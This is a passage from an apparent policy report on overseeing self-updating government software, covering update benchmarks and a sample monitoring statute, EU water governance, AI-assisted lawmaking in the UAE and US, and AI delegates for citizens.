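Suppose a regulator approves any update whose sensitivity is no more than 10 percentage points below the previous version's. The originally approved version detects 41 percent of cases, and each update loses 4 points. Every update passes, and the fifth detects only 21 percent. If the regulator instead compares each update with the originally approved version, the third fails because it is 12 points lower.

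The same holds for the number of decisions that change. Small updates can add up, but a limit measured from the approved version caps their combined effect. That limit alone would still allow a large change between two successive versions. If each differed from the approved version on a different 5 percent of cases, one person in ten would get a different result when the second version replaced the first. The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original version and the latest one.

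US law also limits which version of an older device a company can use as a benchmark for a new one. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has since changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has separately cleared a later version. The August 2025 guidance keeps this rule, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

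But a frozen benchmark can block the changes an optimizer is supposed to make. In the parking example, refitting the approved model to the new data raised the price from €2 to €3, and the engineer's new model raised it to €4. Compared with the old €2, both prices look like departures. Compared with the price from the approved model refitted to the same data, the routine update's price is the same and the engineer's is €1 higher.

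A council that wants prices to follow demand should use the refitted benchmark. A frozen benchmark suits a tool like Allegheny County's if legislators approved how the county would treat a family with given facts. The refitted benchmark cannot detect harm that comes from the data alone, such as a growing burden on one poor district, so it needs separate limits on outcomes.

### A monitoring rule that a legislature could enact

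The rule below is for software that grants or refuses a benefit. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The legislature approves the objective, the permitted actions and one stored version of the software. The agency may change the data, parameters and model within the limits below, but needs a vote to change the objective or the permitted actions.
2. Before each update, the agency runs the approved version, the version in use and the new version on every case from the past three months.
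3. The agency may install the update only if it changes at most 5 percent of decisions compared with the approved version, and at most 2 percent compared with the version in use. The refusal rate for any group named in the statute may not rise more than 1 point above the approved version's rate.
4. Every three months, whether or not the software has changed, an independent auditor checks 400 randomly chosen decisions by hand and publishes the error rate. If it exceeds 15 percent, the agency must stop issuing automated refusals.
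5. The agency reports every failed test to the legislature within 14 days. Only a vote can make a later version the new benchmark.
6. Anyone refused by a version that the agency installed in breach of these limits can have a person decide the case again.

The comparison in step 2 takes little effort because nobody has to know the right answer to see that two versions disagree. But it depends on the agency keeping the approved version in working order, and keeping ordinary logs does not guarantee that.

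The audit in step 4 covers a model that gets worse without changing. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of harmful incidents misses gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. With a sample of 400 and a true error rate of 10 percent, the measured rate will usually fall between 7 and 13 percent, so the auditor would almost certainly notice a rise to 25 percent, but not one to 11 percent.

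Step 6 belongs in the statute because officials can easily withdraw a right that exists only in their own guidance. Gaikwad and colleagues report that a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out, and that its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements.

Because these limits apply to effects, legislators do not have to foresee every technical change. However, the limits could delay a correction. If the approved version wrongly refuses 8 percent of applicants, an update that fixes every case would exceed the 5 percent limit. The agency should therefore be free to suspend refusals immediately while it waits for a vote on the new version. That would have helped in Australia, where ending income averaging meant changing far more than 5 percent of Robodebt's decisions.

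### Why accuracy is not enough for public policy

Doctors broadly agree that a better Fibresolve would find more patients with the disease and raise fewer false alarms. They can also check its answers against tissue samples, which surgeons had taken from 94.7 percent of the 300 patients.

Public policy often lacks both advantages. Suppose two versions of a benefits program each wrongly refuse 100 eligible people. The old version refuses 50 in cities and 50 in the countryside, while the new one refuses 20 in cities and 80 in the countryside. The new version is equally accurate and would pass the test that Fibresolve passed, but rural voters might object strongly.

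The FDA asks companies to look for bias and to test their devices on the different groups of people who will use them. These tests can show that a device works badly for one group, but not how many wrongful refusals in the countryside would be acceptable in return for one fewer in the city. The limit for named groups in step 3 is a political choice. So is the 5 percent limit, which amounts to 5,000 people a year at an agency that decides 100,000 claims.

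Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues for putting such choices before the public. He reviewed 41 policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's decisions and concluded from the research that people cannot do this reliably. The policies therefore give false reassurance and let agency leaders blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

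Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that any human checks work. The agency would publish this report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 surveillance technology has had to be discussed at an open meeting and approved by the council before city departments can use it. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment. He would ban some uses of algorithms because greater accuracy would not make them just.

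This adds the political approval missing from the EU's conformity assessment, but Green is mainly concerned with the decision to adopt an algorithm. Once it is adopted, he wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use it, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group. He gives no rule for when an update needs new approval. Allegheny County's department could have won a vote on its first version in 2016 and still replaced the predicted outcome, the data and the method two years later without another vote. Requiring a vote on every update would be no better for a policy that is updated weekly, because the council would receive 52 reports a year.

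The council could instead vote on the limits for later updates when it votes on the agency's report. Members would decide how many people an update may affect and which groups need protection, and engineers would work within those limits. Members might approve generous limits without understanding them, which would produce the same false reassurance that Green criticizes in human oversight. To make the limits concrete, the council could require the agency to identify the most harmful update the limits would allow and show, before the vote, who would lose their benefits under it.

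## European water policy and experimentalist governance

A council that sets limits for future updates must decide what it wants before it has seen many results. *Experimentalist governance* suits lawmakers who are less certain of their goals. They set a provisional goal, let local bodies pursue it in different ways, compare the results, and then revise both the goal and the methods. The European Union has governed its rivers and lakes in roughly this way since 2000. It doesn't use a policy optimizer, but it has published enough results to test the approach.

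### Goals that change along with the methods

*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) proposed letting local bodies act on their own knowledge, provided they share what they learn with others facing similar problems. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) found this pattern across EU policy, from drug approval to pensions.

Experimentalist governance is a cycle of four steps. National governments and EU institutions first agree on a broad goal, such as full employment or clean water, and on ways to measure progress. National or local bodies then choose how to pursue it. In return for this freedom, they report their results and defend them in a *peer review* before officials who chose other methods. Finally, the participants revise the goal, the measures and the procedure, and may admit new participants whose views they need.

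The cycle suits problems when nobody knows the solution and nobody could impose one alone. The managers of American duck hunting also learn from results, but they mostly keep the same objective.

A legislature usually holds an agency to account by checking whether it followed instructions. That works badly when legislators are unsure what to ask for, because an agency that departs from its instructions may have found something better. Sabel and Zeitlin propose that the agency explain its choice to people who know enough to judge it, which they call *dynamic accountability*. The engineer who replaced the parking model, for example, would have to defend the new one to engineers from other cities.

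### The penalty default

Officials could ignore their peers' advice or report flattering figures. Sabel and Zeitlin's remedy is a *penalty default*, a term they took from a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. It means an outcome so unwelcome that the parties prefer to cooperate.

Suppose a factory orders a machine part, and only the factory knows that each day without it will cost €50,000. If the law makes the supplier pay for every loss from late delivery, the factory has no reason to mention the risk. If the supplier owes only for losses it could foresee, the factory has to disclose the risk before signing, and the two can then agree on a price for faster delivery. The second rule is useful because it gets the factory to share what it knows, even if most parties would have chosen the first.

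European electricity regulation worked similarly. From 1998, regulators, ministries and companies met in the Florence Forum to settle matters such as charges for sending power across borders. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use competition law. Competition cases deal with one company at a time, after the event, so they could not have produced the detailed rules the market needed. But the participants feared the unpredictable results of such cases enough to compromise.

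Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish a penalty default from ordinary bargaining under threat, in which the state could impose a tolerable solution. A penalty default works because the official solution would be a disaster for everyone. That also weakens the threat, because participants may doubt that the authorities would ever carry it out.

### What is democratic about it

Sabel and Zeitlin argue that officials lose some of their authority as experts under peer review, because they must give public reasons for their choices and see those choices compared with other countries'. Opponents at home can point to a neighbour that did better and ask why their own government chose differently. Sabel and Zeitlin do not claim that peer review is democratic in itself, and they concede that it produces rules without the usual vote and control by a legislature.

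Some groups have used the opening to demand a say in policy. In Sweden, a network of charities and other social organizations set out to "break the monopoly" of unions and employers, who had long been the government's main partners on employment policy. In 2003 the ministry gave the network a separate dialogue on the country's plan under the EU employment strategy. Similar demands met strong resistance in Belgium and Denmark. Sabel and Zeitlin say only that such pressure may make a more democratic system possible, and leave the full argument to another work.

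### "Good status" and who defines it

The Water Framework Directive of 2000 replaced seven older, more detailed laws. It required EU governments to bring their rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to "good status" by 2015, a deadline they could postpone to 2027 under certain conditions, as EU Reporter notes. For surface water, good status has a chemical part, based on pollutants, and an ecological part, based largely on plants and animals. The directive left many of the tests for good status to be worked out later. Governments draw up a plan for each river basin every six years, and the third set of plans runs from 2022 to 2027.

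In May 2001 the national water directors set up the Common Implementation Strategy with the Commission's agreement, although the directive had not provided for it. Its working groups write guidance on questions such as how to measure water quality. A coordinating group reviews their work, and the water directors meet twice a year to steer the strategy. The guidance is not binding, and the groups treat it as "living documents" that they can revise. The Commission and national representatives can make parts of it binding, as they did with the rules for reporting.

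Industry and environmental groups may nominate experts to the working groups and comment on drafts. The directive also requires governments to encourage "all interested parties" to take part in preparing the river basin plans.

### Making national measurements comparable

Peer comparison is worthless if each country defines success differently. But a Finnish lake and a Greek river contain different life, so one biological test will not do for both. Governments use their own tests and express the result as a ratio:

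$$\text{EQR} = \frac{\text{observed value}}{\text{reference value}}$$

An *ecological quality ratio* (EQR) divides what a survey finds by a reference value, which is what biologists would expect to find with almost no human disturbance. If an undisturbed stream of a certain type would hold 30 kinds of insects, snails and other invertebrates, and a survey finds 21, the ratio is 0.7. If one country sets the threshold for "good" at 0.6 and its neighbour sets it at 0.8, the same stream would be rated good only in the first country.

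In an exercise called *intercalibration*, experts from countries with similar waters compare their methods and adjust these lines until "good" means about the same everywhere. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2025) credits the exercise with huge progress but finds that countries still differ in how often they take samples and how many pollutants they look for, and that they often rely on expert judgment instead of measurements.

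### The Weser judgment

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice enforced a goal that might seem too vague to enforce, because officials keep redefining it together. Germany planned to deepen the river Weser so that larger ships could reach its ports, and an environmental group sued. The German court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive's ban on letting waters deteriorate applied to individual projects or only guided the six-year plans.

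The Court of Justice ruled that the goals bind every permit. Authorities must refuse a project that may cause a body of water to deteriorate, or may prevent it from reaching good status on time, unless the project qualifies for one of the directive's exemptions.

The judges also decided what counts as deterioration. Biologists put each *quality element*, such as fish or invertebrates, into one of five classes from high to bad, and the worst element sets the class of the whole river. Suppose a river is classed as moderate because its fish are moderate, although its invertebrates are good. If dredging lowers the invertebrates to moderate, the river's class stays the same. Under the judgment this is still a deterioration, because one element has dropped a class. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts.

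The ruling concerned the goal, so it still applied after governments wrote new plans in 2016 and 2022. It also created something close to a penalty default. A developer who cannot show that a project will not lower any element's class risks losing the permit, so the developer has good reason to collect data on the river.

### Results after two decades

The Commission's 2025 report compares the second and third sets of plans in 20 of the 27 EU countries.

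| Share of water bodies | Second plans (2015) | Third plans (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface water with good ecological status or potential | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Surface water with good chemical status | 33.5% | 26.8% |
| Groundwater with good chemical status | 82.2% | 86% |
| Groundwater with enough water | 92.4% | 95% |

The goal was for all surface waters to reach good ecological status. According to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*, most governments told the Commission that they do not expect to meet this goal by 2027, although the third plans are their last chance to do so.

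Part of the poor record reflects better measurement. A river must pass every test to get good status, so more testing lowers the score even if the water stays the same. If a river has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59 percent chance of passing all of them. With eight tests, the chance falls to 43 percent. In Lithuania, the share of surface waters with good chemical status fell by 98.7 percentage points, but the chemical status of 94.6 percent of them is now unknown, so most of the fall reflects missing data rather than new pollution. Mercury and other long-lasting pollutants also dominate the chemical results. Without them, 81 percent of surface waters would pass, about the same share as before.

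Governments failed to carry out many of the measures in their second plans, most often for lack of money. The Commission found that pollution from farming has stopped falling, and that the measures needed to reduce it further "could be politically difficult to adopt". Governments can learn what works elsewhere by comparing results, but officials who already know that farmers use too much fertilizer may lack the votes to act.

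Reviews have also been slow. The third river basin plans were due by March 2022, but many governments were late, and the Commission started legal proceedings against them. Seven countries had still not submitted their plans by the end of September 2023 and had to be left out of the report comparing them. The report came out in February 2025 and relied on data collected from 2016 to 2021, which was by then three to nine years old.

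Most governments made notable efforts to consult the public. But in many plans, officials don't explain how they used the comments they received or whether they reported back to the people who commented. This is a serious gap because the system's claim to be democratic depends on officials giving reasons.

### Who revises the goal

The EU has since revised the directive. National governments adopted the changes on 17 February 2026 after more than three years of negotiation, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* (2026). The bureau, a federation of campaign groups, welcomed new limits on drugs and on the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, but criticized the 2039 compliance date.

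The revision also adds a legal definition of deterioration and two exemptions. WAM's *New legislation enters into force to strengthen protection of water in EU* (2026) explains that one covers works with only temporary effects, such as rebuilding a bridge, and the other activities that move pollution without adding to it, such as dredging. Both exemptions soften the ban on deterioration that the Weser judgment enforced. Governments have until 22 December 2027 to put the changes into national law.

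A second revision may go further. In December 2025 the Commission said it would reopen the directive to make it easier to mine metals and other critical raw materials. Mining companies say the water rules delay their permits. Průmyslová ekologie's *EU připravuje revizi vodní legislativy. Zaměří se i na kritické suroviny* reports that the Commission planned to present its proposal in the second quarter of 2026. On 9 October the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU “strategic projects* (2026) still described the revision as a plan.

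In the theory, participants revise a goal because of what they have learned. Campaigners say the Commission reversed this order. The European Environmental Bureau's *Commission skipped due process in revising water law* (2026) objects that the Commission asked for evidence only in March 2026, three months after its announcement, and that a 2019 review had found the directive fit for purpose. Five groups complained to the European Ombudsman in September. Reuters' *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026) quotes the Commission's reply that its dialogue with governments and other interested parties is "transparent and inclusive". The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

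The dispute shows that a penalty default is reliable only if the parties who fear it cannot easily get it repealed. The threat of a refused permit was supposed to make companies cooperate in protecting the water, but it also gave them a reason to lobby against the rule.

### The critics and the replies

Political scientists have questioned how new the model is and how widely the EU uses it. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU* (2012), Tanja Börzel also asks whether it solves or worsens the EU's democratic deficit. Fossum finds the model useful for studying complex and diverse political systems, but examines how it fits with hierarchical government. In *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, Rhodes notes that much disagreement remains over whether the model is widespread even within the EU.

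The Water Framework Directive supports critics' concerns about the role of parliaments. The European Parliament helped write the directive, but officials and specialists in working groups later settled much of what "good status" means. Scheuerman expects speed to shift such choices to the executive. Here they shifted even though the policy has a six-year cycle, which suggests that technical difficulty can have the same effect.

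Sabel and Zeitlin reply that experts who must criticize one another in public can no longer present their judgment as beyond dispute. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy. But public criticism among experts is less helpful to outsiders who lack the time or training to follow a debate about invertebrate counts, and it gives national parliaments no particular role.

Another objection is that peer review needs the threat of sanctions to work. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that it can be ineffective on its own, but answer that where one procedure lacks sanctions, another in the same field usually has severe ones. Water policy has legal proceedings and the Weser judgment, yet neither got every plan written on time. The Commission also still relies on persuasion. In October 2026 it signed a statement of shared priorities with Belgium's regional ministers (European Commission, *Commission &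 Belgium commit to stronger EU water laws implementation*, 2026).

In 2007, Sabel and Zeitlin described only how the new institutions were meant to work, because they thought the evidence was too thin to judge the effects. Their *Experimentalist Governance* (2012) still used the directive to illustrate their model. The later figures are disappointing, but they cannot show that uniform rules would have done better, because rivers recover slowly and the EU has no comparable group of countries that kept the old laws.

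### What an optimizer could borrow

A policy optimizer searches for better ways to reach its objective but cannot test whether the objective is right. Comparing cities could lead officials to question it. Suppose three cities run parking optimizers that all reach 85 percent occupancy, and each city also reports who pays. In two cities, drivers in the poorest district pay 10 percent of all parking charges, while in the third they pay 35 percent. The third city's officials would have to explain the difference to their peers and the public. They may have a good reason, such as a large hospital in that district. If not, the council could add a limit on what drivers there pay.

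The cities would need their own version of intercalibration. A street that is full all day and 70 percent full all night has an average occupancy of 85 percent, but drivers can never find a space during the day. A city that measured only the average would report success on that street, while one that measured each hour would report failure.

Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, describe the same arrangement within one country, in which central government gives local offices broad discretion, measures their performance, and revises its standards as they learn. National governments could use it with cities or agencies that run similar software.

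Peer review would be far too slow to approve updates, because an optimizer that updates weekly goes through about 313 versions in a six-year cycle. It could still work for reviewing the optimizer's objective. In the cost model used for Greek border testing, the best interval for reviewing an objective was 1,000 days, at a cost of €400 a day. Reviewing it every six years would cost about €530 a day, only a third more. But if the results arrived three years late, as they did for water, the delay would add €440 a day. A city that wanted to improve the process should therefore speed up publication of the results before shortening the cycle.

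Any penalty default must fall on the agency that holds the information. If a welfare agency failed to report, stopping benefit payments would punish claimants. The legislature could instead freeze all updates to the algorithm and require staff to decide every refusal by hand until the agency reported. Claimants would keep their benefits, and the agency would have a reason to report, to avoid a backlog of cases.

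The council should still vote on any new objective, even one that the peers recommend.

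## AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates, and proposals to speed up oversight

Rate limits, sunset clauses and approval plans restrain an optimizer until people can examine it. A government could instead try to speed up lawmakers and overseers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to do this with AI that suggests changes to the law, and some researchers want AI to represent citizens between elections.

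### The UAE's regulatory intelligence office

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside its own secretariat. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will build a database that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI will then track the laws' daily effects, follow legislation abroad, look for gaps and regularly suggest amendments. The Cabinet expects the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent.

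Suppose restaurants must renew a licence every year. If the system detected that inspectors rarely find a fault at renewal and that courts keep cancelling fines for late applications, it might propose a two-year licence. The system would work much like a policy optimizer whose permitted actions are amendments, except that people would decide whether to enact them. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) promises that human legislators will approve and issue all regulations. The system would also simulate a rule's effects before the rule came into force, and monitor compliance through direct links to government databases.

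In January 2026 the UAE government launched a white paper written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. It describes a "digital twin", a live model of the country's rules that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). In September the Cabinet approved a separate AI adviser for ministers, with 32 assistants that analyse policies and legislation, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

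The main system was still unfinished in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hoped to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists the following year. She still presented the 70 percent figure as a target. According to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the government had already updated 90 percent of federal legislation by January. It could therefore make large-scale changes to its laws before the system was ready.

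The country's Federal National Council is only partly elected and has little power over legislation. The UAE's experience can therefore show whether software speeds up lawmaking and produces workable laws, but not whether a parliament could keep control at that speed. The office also belongs to the Cabinet, so the plan speeds up the executive more than anyone who might check it.

Al Hammadi acknowledges that individuals need protection. In her example, an AI agent processes a trade licence application and issues the licence. The applicant should be able to find out who is responsible and contest a mistaken or biased decision. That will be harder if the licensing rules also keep changing. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* expects rules for businesses to change more often if the plan succeeds.

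### How much time faster drafting can save

Software shortens only the steps it helps with. If those steps take up a share $f$ of the total time, and the software makes them $k$ times faster, the share of time saved is

$$S = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a law takes ten months, with four for research and drafting and six for consultation, debate and votes. Software that makes research and drafting ten times faster would save 36 percent of the total time. Even if that work were instant, the saving would be 40 percent. To save 70 percent, the government would also have to shorten consultation and debate, which Rosa thinks a democracy cannot hurry.

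The target is more plausible where few people outside the executive can delay a bill, because research and drafting then take up more of the total time. Faster drafting would not shorten the European Union's 17-month average for laws agreed at first reading, because that average excludes drafting.

Legislators can use the same tools to prepare for a debate. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Priestley, a US lawmaker, asks a large language model to review draft bills and suggest revisions. When she used AI to see how other states protect the data they hold, she found a California law, consulted a digital rights group and introduced a bill based on that law. AI shortened her search, but she still decided what to propose. A council member could ask a model to explain how two versions of the parking software differ, though she would still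 need an engineer to check the answer.

### Draft transport rules in 20 minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that a department of a democratic government, the US Department of Transportation, planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. The 16 federal rules that GAO timed took about four years on average, but that figure includes later stages.

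At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. He had it produce a notice of proposed rulemaking on a topic from the audience, but one employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. According to meeting notes, Zerzan told colleagues that the department did not need perfect or even very good rules, and that it wanted "good enough."

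One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. But two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to find mistakes in the drafts.

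*AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso, 2025) compared a final rule AI drafted for a department with one the department had issued. The AI's recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on their evidence, and its explanations were thin. It did better at summarizing comments. Models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison may no longer describe what Gemini can do.

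But counting supporters can mislead even when the model classifies every comment correctly. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule. Suppose 10,000 people send the same letter in favour of a rule requiring a new brake, and one engineer shows that the brake fails in the cold. A tally would show almost unanimous support, even though the one objection might be a good reason to abandon the rule.

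### Legal limits and the time to check

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does not forbid US agencies from using AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, explain that the final rule must show reasoned judgment, supported by evidence and responsive to significant comments. If it does, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI. A court will strike down a rule that ignores important evidence, whether a person or a machine wrote it. They suggest that an agency is safer if officials choose from three possible standards set out by the AI, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, than if they adopt its only proposal.

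An article on the blog Notice & Comment argues for a stricter duty. Courts already require agencies to explain the assumptions behind mathematical models, so an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and checked the results. If a well-written rule rests on a poor analysis, the agency might win under the first view because its published reasons look sound, but under the stricter duty opponents could attack the method behind them.

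Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that the number of people available to check AI output should limit how much AI an agency uses. Suppose checking a draft takes 200 hours, and staff have 2,000 hours a month for it. They can check ten drafts a month, whether each took a lawyer half a year or Gemini 20 minutes to write. If managers send them 40, they have only 50 hours for each, and the checks become a formality.

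Ascher would also rule out tasks that are as hard to check as to do. A lawyer can confirm that a rule agrees with one court decision, but confirming that it agrees with every relevant decision means doing the research again. Summaries of public comments may be just as hard to check. An agency could test the software on comments from an old rulemaking, where staff had already identified the important objections, before using it on new ones.

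These limits protect the quality of each rule, but courts and legislators would still have more rules to examine. If an agency doubled its output, its overseers would need twice the capacity to examine each rule as closely as before.

### Society in the loop

Engineers call a person who supervises an automated system a *human in the loop*. That person can correct errors and gives the public someone to hold responsible, but cannot settle a society's trade-offs alone. Rahwan therefore proposes *society in the loop*, which combines human supervision with a social contract. Under that contract, the affected groups negotiate the values an algorithm must respect and monitor whether it does.

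He says that lawyers and ethicists can often recognize a moral problem but can't state it in a form that engineers can program. Engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that ethicists can assess, and even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. Someone must also measure the harm to third parties, such as the danger to pedestrians from a car designed to protect its passengers.

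One of Rahwan's remedies is to ask the public directly. He and his colleagues built an online survey about dilemmas involving self-driving cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. A survey of that size can reveal common moral expectations, but people who choose to answer online may differ from the wider public. It also doesn't show what a government should do when large groups disagree.

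### How generative social choice works

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, offers one way to handle such disagreement. People write their opinions in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of options, as ordinary voting requires. A language model then helps produce a short list of statements that represents their views proportionally.

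The model has two tasks. It predicts how strongly each person would agree with a statement that the person has never seen, and it writes new statements that should appeal to a group of a given size. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement should represent $r = n/k$ people. In every round, the procedure picks

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; u_{(r)}(s)$$

where $u_{(r)}(s)$ is the $r$-th highest agreement score for statement $s$ among the people who do not yet have a statement. It assigns $s^*$ to the $r$ people who agree with it most, sets them aside and starts again with the rest.

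Suppose 100 residents write about parking and the city wants five statements. Sixty want lower prices, 20 want the revenue spent on buses, and 20 want more spaces for disabled drivers. If the city picked the five most popular statements, all five might demand lower prices. Under this procedure, each statement represents 20 people, so the majority gets three statements and each minority gets one.

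The method guarantees that if any 20 residents would all rate some statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them will receive a statement they rate 8 or higher. In the round when the first of them receives a statement, all 20 are still available, so the procedure could pick the statement they all like. If it picks a different one, that statement must also score at least 8 with 20 people, including the resident who received it.

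The proof assumes that the model predicts every score correctly and finds the best statement. The city can test the first assumption by showing residents the statements and comparing their real ratings with the predictions. The second is harder to test, because nobody can list every sentence the model might have written. Even a perfect list only describes what people think, so the council must still decide how much to spend on buses.

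### AI delegates for citizens

A more ambitious proposal would give each citizen an AI delegate that judges new policies on their behalf. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) hope for "democratic agents" that negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time. In the parking example, such delegates could check each Monday's price before it took effect and block it if most residents would reject it.

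A delegate first needs information about what its citizen cares about. Edelman and colleagues argue that records of choices are a poor guide because they show what someone chose but not why. A woman who pays €4 to park every day may think the price is fair, or may have no other way to reach her sick mother. Written statements of values explain more, but slogans can distort them. They propose a *thick model of value*, a structured record that separates lasting values from passing wishes and includes the reasons behind them. With a record of why the woman parks there, the delegate could infer that she would welcome a new bus route to the same place. Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

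Accuracy alone would not make delegates reliable. Suppose 52 percent of residents support a new price, and the delegates judge about 85 percent of residents correctly. If they misjudge supporters and opponents equally often, they report

$$0.52 \times 0.85 + 0.48 \times 0.15 = 0.514$$

or 51.4 percent support, so the majority survives. But suppose they misjudge 20 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents. Their overall accuracy is still about 85 percent, yet they report

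$$0.52 \times 0.80 + 0.48 \times 0.10 = 0.464$$

and the price loses. Such lopsided errors are likely if all the delegates run on the same language model, which may misread the same kinds of people everywhere. The city should therefore measure errors separately for each side and each social group.

### Why a predicted yes is not consent

Even perfect predictions would face the serious objection that consent is something a person does. A surgeon may not operate merely because software is 95 percent sure that the patient would sign the consent form. Asking the patient gives them a chance to refuse, bargain or set conditions, which they lose if a prediction replaces the question.

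Discussion also changes the opinions a delegate predicts. Residents might favour a higher evening price until they hear from nurses who finish work after the last bus. A delegate trained on the residents' earlier answers would still approve the price. Engineers could try to predict what residents would think after a discussion, but they could check those predictions only by holding real discussions with at least some residents.

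The policy may also change people's opinions. Rahwan notes that smartphones altered what people accept as private. Drivers who have paid a high price for years may get used to it and stop objecting, and their delegates would record this as approval.

Defenders of delegates can reply that representatives already act without asking voters about each decision. Citizens could authorize the delegates by vote, audit their predictions and overrule them, all less often than the weekly updates. For example, the city could ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents about recent decisions every three months. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would usually expose the error that turned 52 percent support into 46.4 percent. A citizens' jury could discuss a few of the same decisions to show where discussion changes the answer.

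The comparison with representatives has limits. A member of parliament argues in public, can change her mind during a debate, and may lose her seat. A delegate has nothing to lose, and its citizen may never look at its decisions. The reply therefore works best if delegates can pause updates but cannot approve any that the council has not authorized. If delegates wrongly paused one update in 20, drivers would pay an outdated price for two or three weeks a year. The reply is weakest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as removing a child from home, because overruling the delegate three months later would be too late for the family.
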